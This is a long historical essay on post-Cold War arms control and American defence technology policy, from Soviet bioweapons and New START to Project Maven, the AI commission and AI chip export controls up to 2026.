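Western governments knew far less about the Soviet biological weapons programme than about the nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then expanded its work in secret, much of it through Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, reached Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, reached the United States in 1992. They described a programme with tens of thousands of staff that had worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

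President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and that September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to a series of visits to one another's sites. British and American teams visited some of Biopreparat's institutes, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

Cooperation went further in other former Soviet republics. Kazakhstan let the Americans dismantle an enormous anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, and in 2002 an American team destroyed anthrax that the Soviet military had buried on an island in the Aral Sea. Inside Russia, American programmes could pay former weapons scientists to do civilian research, but they could not establish what the military had kept. Biological disarmament is harder to verify than the destruction of missile silos, which inspectors can count and watch being demolished, because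 a collection of bacteria fits in a freezer and scientists keep their expertise.

The biological part of Nunn–Lugar gradually came to resemble a public health programme. It trained laboratory staff to handle dangerous germs safely and set up systems for spotting outbreaks, particularly in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. By fiscal year 2016 this work made up nearly 60 per cent of the Pentagon's threat reduction budget request. Russia also used the work for propaganda. In 2022 it accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories that had received Nunn–Lugar money, and United Nations officials replied that they knew of no such programme.

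### Keeping warheads without exploding them

American weapons scientists also had to change their work. For nearly fifty years, the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had designed new warheads and tested them by detonating them, in later years under the Nevada desert. The last explosive test was in September 1992. A moratorium, initially set for nine months, began that October, and the United States has kept to it since. With no new Soviet weapons to match, the case for new American designs was weak, and an end to testing would make it harder for other countries to develop their own.

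The laboratories still needed to know whether the old warheads would work. Plutonium, explosives and plastics all age, and the government now meant to keep warheads decades longer than their designers had planned. Under Stockpile Stewardship, which Congress set up in 1993, scientists combine several kinds of partial evidence in place of a test. Engineers take some warheads apart each year and look for changes. Physicists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives, stopping short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and use giant lasers to briefly recreate some of the conditions inside a thermonuclear explosion. They use the results to improve computer simulations, which they check against records from about a thousand past tests. If a part looks doubtful, the laboratories refurbish or replace it.

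A test explosion would be stronger proof than any of this that a warhead will work, and the designers who had seen real tests were growing old. Congress therefore wanted regular assessments, and since 1996 the laboratory directors have had to certify every year that the programme is meeting its objectives. They have always done so, including on 22 September 2025, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

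After the Cold War, the US nuclear weapons laboratories gave up test explosions and their work changed, but their cost did not fall greatly. In the mid-1990s the Clinton administration planned to spend roughly $4.5 billion a year on stockpile stewardship. By fiscal year 2024 Congress was providing about $19 billion for all of the energy department's nuclear weapons work. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one includes new factories and warhead components and reflects thirty years of inflation.

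### Missile defence moves to the theatre

During the Cold War, missile defence was mainly meant to protect American territory from long-range missiles. The 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fired Scuds at troops and cities in the region, drew attention to shorter-range ones. Aspin reordered the programme's priorities in May 1993, and the Bottom-Up Review confirmed his decision that September.

According to Lang (2016), an Army historian writing in *SMDC History*, the Bush administration had planned to spend $39 billion on missile defence over the period. Aspin's reviewers cut this to $18 billion, which explains the $21 billion that the review claimed to save. They gave $12 billion of the $18 billion to theatre defence, which protects troops and allies in one region. This covered an improved version of the Patriot, a ship-based interceptor, the higher-reaching system now known as THAAD, and a second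 naval system. Another $3 billion was for research.

National missile defence got about $600 million a year. The reviewers had considered a full programme that would have put a first system into service by 2004, but they settled for keeping the technology and the industry alive. They accepted that a working system might then take 10 to 15 years after it was ordered. The cheaper plan also fitted the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited national missile defences. Aspin wanted one change to the treaty's interpretation, so that the United States could test theatre systems freely.

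The priority given to theatre missile defence held for less than a decade. President George W. Bush, citing North Korea and Iran, withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. His administration installed interceptors in Alaska in 2004, the year planned under the rejected programme. Trump's Golden Dome project has since revived the older goal of shielding the whole country. The theatre systems have outlasted the priority they were given, and American forces still use both Patriot and THAAD.

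### Russia stops accepting help

Nunn–Lugar operated in Russia under a 1992 agreement that gave American contractors legal protection and was due to expire in June 2013. In mid-2012 the United States sent Russia a draft extension that kept most of the original terms, which had been written when Russia could not afford to secure its own weapons. By 2012 it could, and its officials did not want American contractors inside sensitive military sites. In October they indicated that they were ready to let the agreement lapse.

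Joint work by the United States and Russia on missiles, warhead storage and chemical weapons ended. A narrower agreement allowed the two countries to keep improving security at other nuclear sites, and the US energy department expected this work to continue. In late 2014, Russia said it would accept no more help securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. By then, some members of Congress also wanted to stop funding the work because of Russia's attack on Ukraine. Legislation for fiscal year 2016 barred new contracts with Russia unless the energy secretary granted a waiver.

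Russia had begun to withdraw from cooperation with the United States on weapons security more than a year before it seized Crimea, so the war in Ukraine cannot fully explain why that cooperation broke down. Russia had originally agreed to it as much out of poverty as out of goodwill. Even without a new rivalry, Americans would probably have lost some of their access to Russian sites once Moscow could pay its own guards.

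### The treaties lapse

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces was the first to end. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the Trump administration withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit.

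That left New START, signed in 2010, as the last agreement limiting the two largest arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and the required data exchanges stopped, although both governments said they would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

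Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump did not take up the offer and called for a better treaty that included China. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. China's arsenal has passed 600 warheads and may reach 1,000 by 2030, which gives his argument some support. But the United States and Russia still have about 4,000 each, and Washington gave up its limits on Russia without gaining any on China. Russia wants Britain and France included.

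Talks have produced little since the treaty expired. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start negotiating soon. By August there was no dialogue, and a source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In October the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and said nothing about negotiating cuts (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

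### Testing returns to the agenda

At the end of October 2025 Trump announced on social media that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He didn't say what kind of test he meant. DiNanno said the following February that the president was referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' own moratoria. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States would return to testing. He ruled out the huge atmospheric explosions of the early Cold War, SpaceWar reported.

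The accusations concern much smaller explosions. The two officials said that China had carried out a test in June 2020 and tried to hide it by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* records their claim that an international monitoring station picked up the signal. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2026), who favours testing, cites an earlier congressional committee's warning that Chinese tests "may be continuing". These claims justify an investigation but do not prove that China has conducted such tests.

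Kimball (2025), who heads the Arms Control Association, wants the five recognised nuclear powers to hold technical talks on ways to settle doubts about very small explosions at former test sites. Such talks would at least address the accusation that China has cheated. An American test would not show whether it had, and might help China more than the United States. The experts in Losey (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States has exploded more than 1,000 devices and China 45, so China would probably learn more from each new one.

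American policy on nuclear testing remained unsettled in late 2026. Dina Titus, a congresswoman from Nevada, had introduced a bill to ban explosive tests, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In August, Yeaw was still defending preparations to resume them, Salem (2026) reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*.

### Skills and scrap metal

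The most durable result of the 1990s was the destruction of Russian submarines and missile silos. Russia can build new ones, and no treaty limits how many now that New START has ended, but that takes years and money. Putting warheads in storage offers less protection, because Russia can load some of them onto existing missiles much faster.

Institutions survived where one government could keep paying for them or find other partners. The Nunn–Lugar programme now works with more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. American scientists also kept working on ways to detect secret nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 the energy department's nuclear security agency set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). Access to Russian sites, inspections and treaty limits depended on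 Moscow's continuing consent, and all three have ended. The remaining detection work is more valuable as a result, because Americans now have to assess from a distance what they could once inspect in person.

Any new warhead would draw on the skills that Stockpile Stewardship preserved at the laboratories, which have maintained the existing warheads for three decades. On 24 November two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, asked the Pentagon about its plans for new lower-yield nuclear weapons, as Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reports.

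## The American turn to China and Russia, 2014 to 2021

In its reviews of the 1990s, the Pentagon assumed that American forces would have better weapons than any opponent. By 2014 its leaders no longer assumed this. Over the next seven years they moved China and Russia to the top of their list of threats and started their first well-known AI programmes. Congress, meanwhile, set up a commission to work out what AI meant for national security.

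### The Third Offset

In a speech on 15 November 2014, Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defence, warned that America's technological advantage was eroding and announced a Defense Innovation Initiative to restore it. The main reason was the recovery of two old rivals. TheBlaze's *Reagan Praised as Hagel Announces Game-Changing Military Strategy* (2014), which carries an Associated Press report, describes Hagel as wary of "a more muscular Russia and China". While the United States had spent thirteen years fighting insurgents who had no air force, both countries had bought long-range missiles and air defences that could keep American ships and aircraft at a distance. World Politics Review's *Hagel’s ‘Third Offset Strategy’ Key to Maintaining U.S. Military Supremacy* adds that rivals were catching up just as Congress was limiting the Pentagon's budget.

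An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an enemy's advantage in numbers. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to balance the larger Soviet army. From the 1970s it developed guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. Others had since copied much of that technology, so the Pentagon wanted a third offset. The idea came from Hagel's deputy, Bob Work. Hagel deserves some credit for giving him political cover, according to CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014), but President Obama announced Hagel's resignation nine days after the speech. (Work had previously run CNAS, a Washington think tank.)

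Hagel's list of promising technologies included robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing, according to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014). By the end of 2015, Work had made autonomy and AI the main focus. He wanted machines that could spot patterns in data that arrived too fast for people to analyse, software to help commanders decide, equipment to help individual soldiers, crewed aircraft and ships that worked with uncrewed ones, and networked weapons that could keep operating after an enemy jammed their communications. People would still decide when to use lethal force.

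Hagel had also admitted that the Pentagon did not dominate the technologies it hoped to use and that it would have to ask businesses and universities for help. The department had led the work on stealth, but commercial companies were leading on AI.

Hagel expected the Defense Innovation Initiative's effect on the budget to "scale up" over time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*. In February 2016 the Pentagon requested about $3.6 billion for it in fiscal year 2017, as part of roughly $18 billion over five years. The money also covered undersea systems, munitions and electronic warfare. The $3.6 billion was about 0.6 per cent of that year's $583 billion defence request, which is very little for an initiative meant to preserve American military superiority. Trump's officials later dropped the name but kept many of the ideas.

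### Two strategies that put rivals first

The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2017 called China and Russia "revisionist powers" that wanted to reshape the world against American interests. A month later Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, published a National Defense Strategy that made "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism" the Pentagon's main concern. It was the first defence strategy since the Cold War to do so, according to the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney. Mattis also acknowledged that the United States no longer had unchallenged superiority in every kind of warfare.

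The 2018 National Defense Strategy gave lower priority to terrorist groups, insurgents, and regional powers such as Iran and North Korea. Under the old two-war standard, the military had planned to be able to fight two such powers at once. Elbridge Colby, the strategy's principal author, wanted a "fundamental shift" in planning and investment, and accepted that the United States would be able to fight only one major power at a time.

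The new strategy planned for one war instead of two, but against a far stronger opponent. The planners of 1993 had assumed that American forces could sail to a friendly port and assemble there in reasonable safety, but China could attack the ports, the ships and the satellites that guided them. China or Russia might also seize territory within days, for instance in Taiwan or the Baltic states, and then threaten nuclear war against anyone who tried to take it back. American forces near the front therefore had to survive the opening attack and stop the invasion early. Mattis relied on deterrence and allies to discourage a second enemy from joining in.

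Critics complained that the term "great-power competition" gave planners little practical guidance and treated China and Russia as the same problem. The Biden administration accepted the second criticism in 2022, when it ranked China above Russia as a long-term challenge.

The strategy also listed AI and autonomy among the technologies that would decide future wars. The defense budget grew quickly, to about $700 billion in fiscal year 2018 and $716 billion in 2019, but comparatively little of the increase went to new technology. Andrew Hunter, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told a House committee in January 2020 that the growth in investment was "highly concentrated" in prototypes and in buying more from existing production lines. The strategy had made the Middle East a lower priority, but the Pentagon sent about 14,000 more troops there between May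 and October 2019, as tension with Iran rose.

### Project Maven and the Google protest

In April 2017, Work, who had stayed on under Trump, created a small team to bring AI into military use quickly. It was officially the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team but was better known as Project Maven. Despite the promises of the Third Offset speeches, AI before 2017 was "far from being a strategic military priority", according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center.

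Maven began because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. People labelled vehicles, buildings and other objects in thousands of images, and contractors used the images to train software to find similar objects in new footage. An analyst then checked whatever the software flagged. The team had a first version working in the Middle East by the end of 2017, which was fast by Pentagon standards. Maven's budget was reportedly about $70 million in its first year and $131 million in fiscal year 2018.

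Google was one of the contractors, and many of its employees learned this only in early 2018. That April, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying the company "should not be in the business of war". Managers replied that the contract was worth only $9 million and that the software merely flagged images for people to review. But leaked emails suggested that executives hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year. The protesters also pointed out that the military uses drone video to choose targets, so better software for reading the video helps it carry out strikes even if people review the images.

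Robert Work argued that the protesters were ignoring the lives the technology could save. He also found it odd that Google objected to working with the Pentagon while opening an AI centre in China, because he thought the Chinese army would eventually benefit from its research. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

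The protest did little to slow Maven. Other companies took over, especially Palantir, a data-analysis firm, and the software grew into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen. In 2023 much of Maven became a permanent programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images. American forces used it in February 2024 to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and by May 2025 the limit on Palantir's main Maven contract had reached about $1.3 billion. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Still, the protest showed the Pentagon that relying on commercial technology carried a risk, because a supplier's staff could object and the supplier could leave.

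### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

In June 2018 the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to spread AI across the armed forces. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had led Maven. The JAIC started with two uncontroversial projects, predicting when helicopter parts would fail and mapping wildfires and floods from the air. Its budget rose from about $90 million in fiscal year 2019 to more than $200 million the next year. In September 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a $2 billion programme of longer-term AI research.

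The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) had little power over the Army, Navy and Air Force, which controlled most of the data and money it needed. Congress tried to strengthen it in January 2021 by making its director report to the deputy secretary of defence. A year later the Pentagon merged the JAIC, which was less than four years old, with its data and digital offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

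### A commission to reassess AI

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). A year earlier, China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to the NSCAI's *Preface*, the commission had to study American competitiveness, research, the workforce, international cooperation, and the risks and ethics of military AI. Congress and the executive branch chose its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was chair, and Work, by then out of government, was vice chair. The commission issued several interim reports and published its final report, about 750 pages long, in March 2021.

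Schmidt and Work's central judgement in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* was that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China was "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". They also worried about chips, because one plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from mainland China, made the vast majority of the most advanced ones. At the report's launch, Work said America was two generations ahead of China in advanced hardware but might fall two generations behind if China took Taiwan, according to a post by WestExec, a consulting firm.

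In many ways this was a defence review. The biggest difference from Aspin's in 1993 was that he had to fit his force under a budget ceiling, while the commissioners could propose new spending without saying who would pay for it. They urged the Pentagon to retire old systems that would be of little use in a war fought with AI, but the summary of NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* lists no ships or aircraft to give up.

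### The targets and what came of them

The commissioners wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with shared data, trained staff and common computing systems. They also called for a White House council on technology, a new agency to turn research into products, a government academy for digital specialists and easier immigration for skilled workers. The targets in the table below come mainly from the NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, and the result for civilian research comes from CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*.

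| Recommendation | Target | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-defence AI research | $2 billion in fiscal year 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in 2026 | About $3.3 billion in 2025, when the target was $16 billion |
| Pentagon AI research | At least $8 billion a year by 2025 | About $1.8 billion requested for AI in fiscal year 2025 |
| National Technology Foundation | $1 billion in fiscal year 2022, rising to $20 billion in 2026 | Not created; the National Science Foundation opened a technology directorate in 2022 |
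| Chip factories and research | About $35 billion, plus a 40 per cent tax credit | $52.7 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, plus a 25 per cent credit, later raised to 35 per cent |
| National AI research institutes | Three times the existing seven | 25 by 2023 |
| Shared computing for researchers | $30 million a year | A pilot scheme from January 2024 |
| Digital Service Academy | $40 million to start | Not created |

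The Pentagon figures are only roughly comparable, because "AI" can cover different things in a budget. The commission's staff estimated that the department was spending about $1.5 billion a year on core AI research in 2021, but warned of large and uncertain errors in the data. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, had to begin by asking where the money was going.

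Chips were the commission's clearest success, though it deserves only part of the credit. Its chip proposals largely echoed a law that Congress had already passed but not funded, according to *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research*, from the SIA. The SIA is the chip industry's trade association and had its own interest in the funding.

Simple counts of the recommendations are less useful, partly because they give a small study the same weight as a $32 billion research budget. The commission said that more than 19 had gone into the defence act for fiscal year 2021 (ExecutiveGov, 2021). *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter item, claims that the commission's ideas appeared in over 190 laws that year, which cannot be right, because Congress passed far fewer laws than that in 2021.

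The commissioners' belief that the United States would lose if it relied too heavily on private companies looks too pessimistic so far. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS, and American companies kept producing many of the world's best models with far less federal money than planned. CSIS argues that public funding is still necessary for work that firms have less reason to pay for, such as early research, security and understanding how models reach their answers. That is a good reason to spend more on those subjects, but it does not show that $32 billion is the right amount.

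### What the commission said about testing

The commissioners wanted "justified confidence" in AI systems, meaning good grounds for expecting a system to work as intended. Ordinary weapons testing could not provide this, because it suits weapons such as missiles, whose designers usually know the conditions in which they will fail. Object-recognition software can do well on familiar images and then fail on slightly different ones, and these failures are hard to predict. An enemy may also find inputs that fool it. The NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* concluded that "an entirely new type" of testing was necessary.

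They asked the Pentagon to test AI systems continuously, including after deployment, and to build test ranges and simulations. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to supply standards and tools for judging AI. They also wanted each important security agency to appoint a full-time official for responsible AI, which only the Pentagon had at the time.

The funding did not match the language. The items in the table that most directly concern testing and oversight are $25 million for AI testbeds, $21.5 million for the responsible AI officials and their staff, and $1.2 million for independent testing centres. Together they come to less than $48 million a year, compared with $8 billion for Pentagon AI research. Some of the research money would presumably have gone to testing, but the commissioners did not say how much.

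Progress on testing military AI was slow. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, took up the problem in *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), and in March 2025 CNAS (2025) was still urging the Pentagon to develop measurable standards and shared simulation tools. American forces used AI anyway, and by June 2026 its use had been confirmed in at least two operations, in Venezuela and Iran, according to the Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026).

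The commission's testing chapter is mostly about whether the government's own AI would work. Governments later became just as concerned about dangerous capabilities in private companies' models, and from 2023 they set up institutes to test those models.

### Autonomous and nuclear weapons

The commissioners opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they argued that properly designed and tested weapons of this kind can comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorises their use. Once a commander had authorised an attack on a target, the weapon could carry out the rest by itself. A weapon operating for a long time in a crowded city would need fresh human approval more often than one under the sea, where conditions change less.

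The commissioners rejected a treaty banning autonomous weapons for several reasons. Governments had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon after years of talks at the United Nations. Inspectors could not confirm that a weapon lacked autonomy without examining its code, which no military would readily show them. The commissioners also expected Russia and China to sign and then cheat, so a ban would mainly restrain countries that obey the law.

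Opponents reply that nobody can trust a fully autonomous weapon to tell a soldier from a civilian or to judge whether an attack would kill too many bystanders. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts this view with the commission's confidence that proper design and testing would be enough. The commission's judgment that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons is hard to reconcile with its finding, in the testing chapter, that AI needed an entirely new kind of testing.

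The commissioners worried that automated systems might start a war by accident, by misreading one another or reacting so quickly that leaders had no time to calm a crisis. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. AI could still help with tasks such as detecting a launch. They also recommended regular talks with both countries on AI and crises, and research into ways of verifying future agreements.

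No one could verify the nuclear promise either. The commissioners supported it anyway because each country would have less reason to automate its own launch system if it believed that the others had not done so. They probably also favored it because it only restated American policy, while a ban would have taken away weapons the Pentagon wanted. The Biden administration put the commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review of 2022. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, though Russia did not join them.

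### Conflicts of interest and the Chinese threat

Several commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from their advice. Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, and others came from Microsoft and Google. Schmidt left the board of Google's parent company in 2019 and then invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor, according to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), a repost of a *Wired* article. Some recommendations encouraged the Pentagon to work more closely with the technology industry. One called for computing services from "a pool of vetted cloud providers". In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which had all had executives on the commission.

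This does not show that the commission caused the awards, because the Pentagon was trying to buy cloud computing before the commission existed and few other companies could have supplied it. A panel without industry members would also have known less about the technology. In the commission's defence, it reached its conclusions by consensus, and its members included academics and former officials. Some recommendations went against large companies' interests. The commissioners warned that AI was becoming concentrated in too few firms and wanted public money to help smaller firms and universities.

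The commission also pointed to its openness, including five public meetings and more than 2,500 pages of released material, but much of this was legally required. The commission had argued in court that open-records and open-meetings laws did not apply to it, and lost on both points, in December 2019 and June 2020, in a suit brought by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. Members could best have addressed their conflicts of interest by staying out of decisions about markets in which their own companies competed.

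Critics also accused the commission of exaggerating China's strength to justify more spending. The commissioners called China a peer in many areas but did not claim that it led overall. In 2021, "peer" overstated China's position in large language models, which soon came to dominate the field. China had nothing as good when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. The commission's longer-term warning has proved more accurate, since by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind in cyber skills. The commissioners were also right that chips were a serious American weakness, and in October 2022 the United States began using export controls to exploit China's own dependence on foreign chips.

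## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States stopped selling China its best AI chips and many of the tools for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, has rewritten the rules repeatedly since then, sometimes loosening them. By late 2026 an American company could apply to sell China a chip that had been banned in 2023. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia, however, needed permission to rent large numbers of the same chip to Chinese customers.

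### From a short lead to the longest possible

American officials had long tolerated Chinese progress in chips, provided that China stayed behind the United States. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that policy on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old approach as a "sliding scale" that required the United States to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

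Sullivan was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the work of his AI commission. In March 2021 the commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and within eighteen months the government had gone beyond that advice. Sullivan also said that export controls had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in its military equipment, which he took as evidence that controls could wear down an opponent's forces as well as prevent sales.

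Officials who want a two-generation lead can measure it and stop adding rules once they have it, but the goal of the largest possible lead has no such endpoint. Each time China catches up a little, or a company finds a legal way to keep selling there, officials have a case for another rule.

### Which chips and which tools

BIS issued the first rule three weeks later, on 7 October. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), Kendler explicitly described it as a way to carry out Sullivan's new aim. The reasons BIS gave in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) were mostly military. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning, run autonomous systems and monitor its own citizens. It added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removed barriers between civilian companies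 and the army, so American sellers often couldn't tell who would end up using a product. BIS therefore restricted the most powerful chips for all Chinese buyers.

A chip needed a licence if it met two tests. First, it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Second, it had a processing score of at least 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip could perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both tests. It had a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second and could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992.

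BIS would normally refuse a licence. It also claimed authority over many chips made abroad, under the foreign direct product rule. An advanced chip made in Taiwan with American software or equipment can fall under American law even if it never enters the United States. Without this provision the controls would have had little effect, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made in Taiwan.

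The other half of the rule was meant to stop China from making such chips itself. American companies needed a licence to supply tools or parts to a Chinese factory that could make any of the following:

- logic chips of an advanced transistor design at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, the usual working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or below
- NAND flash storage with at least 128 layers

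American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help these factories, even with foreign equipment. Companies needed one too if they sold parts to Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking tools. Kendler acknowledged that controls work better when other countries join in. Japan and the Netherlands, which make machines that American companies don't, introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

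### The 2023 update

Nvidia soon began making versions of its chips for China, the A800 and the H800, with a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it met the thresholds for both transfer rate and processing power, so Nvidia did not have to reduce the processing power.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer test. Any data-centre chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. To stop companies from avoiding the rule by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, a lower category covered chips with scores of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. BIS explained that weaker chips had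 still been useful for training AI with military applications.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended licence requirements to many more countries, and to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever it operated. Companies had complained that the first rule came too fast. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

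Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. It scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit, and its density of about 2.9 was also under the density limit. The table shows how the treatment of five Nvidia chips changed. The scores come from applying the Commerce Department's formula to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Score | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
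| A100 | 4,992 | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused | Case by case |
| H800 | about 15,800 | No licence needed | Licence normally refused | Case by case |
| H20 | 2,368 | Not yet on sale | Allowed until April 2025 | Case by case |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Not yet on sale | Licence normally refused | Case by case |
| B200 | about 36,000 | Not yet on sale | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

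In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to an AI processor. Chinese companies could design processors, but they depended heavily on South Korean firms for the memory.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to regulate the global supply of AI chips. The "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025 divided countries into three tiers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). Close allies could buy fairly freely, China remained shut out, and most countries were in a middle tier with national limits equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years. Data-centre operators that met security conditions could get more. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone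 who steals them can run the model.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious users while making it available to countries that accepted safeguards. Chip companies and many middle-tier governments objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later. The same day, according to the firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break American law. During the eighteen months before the replacement arrived, companies had to guess which parts of the old rule still applied.

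### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, but in July the administration said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, so Nvidia sold few.

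On 8 December Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200 for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the Commerce Department's measure. BIS put the decision into law the following month in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS now considers licences case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The processing limit is just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, and is more than four times the score that had triggered a licence requirement since 2022.

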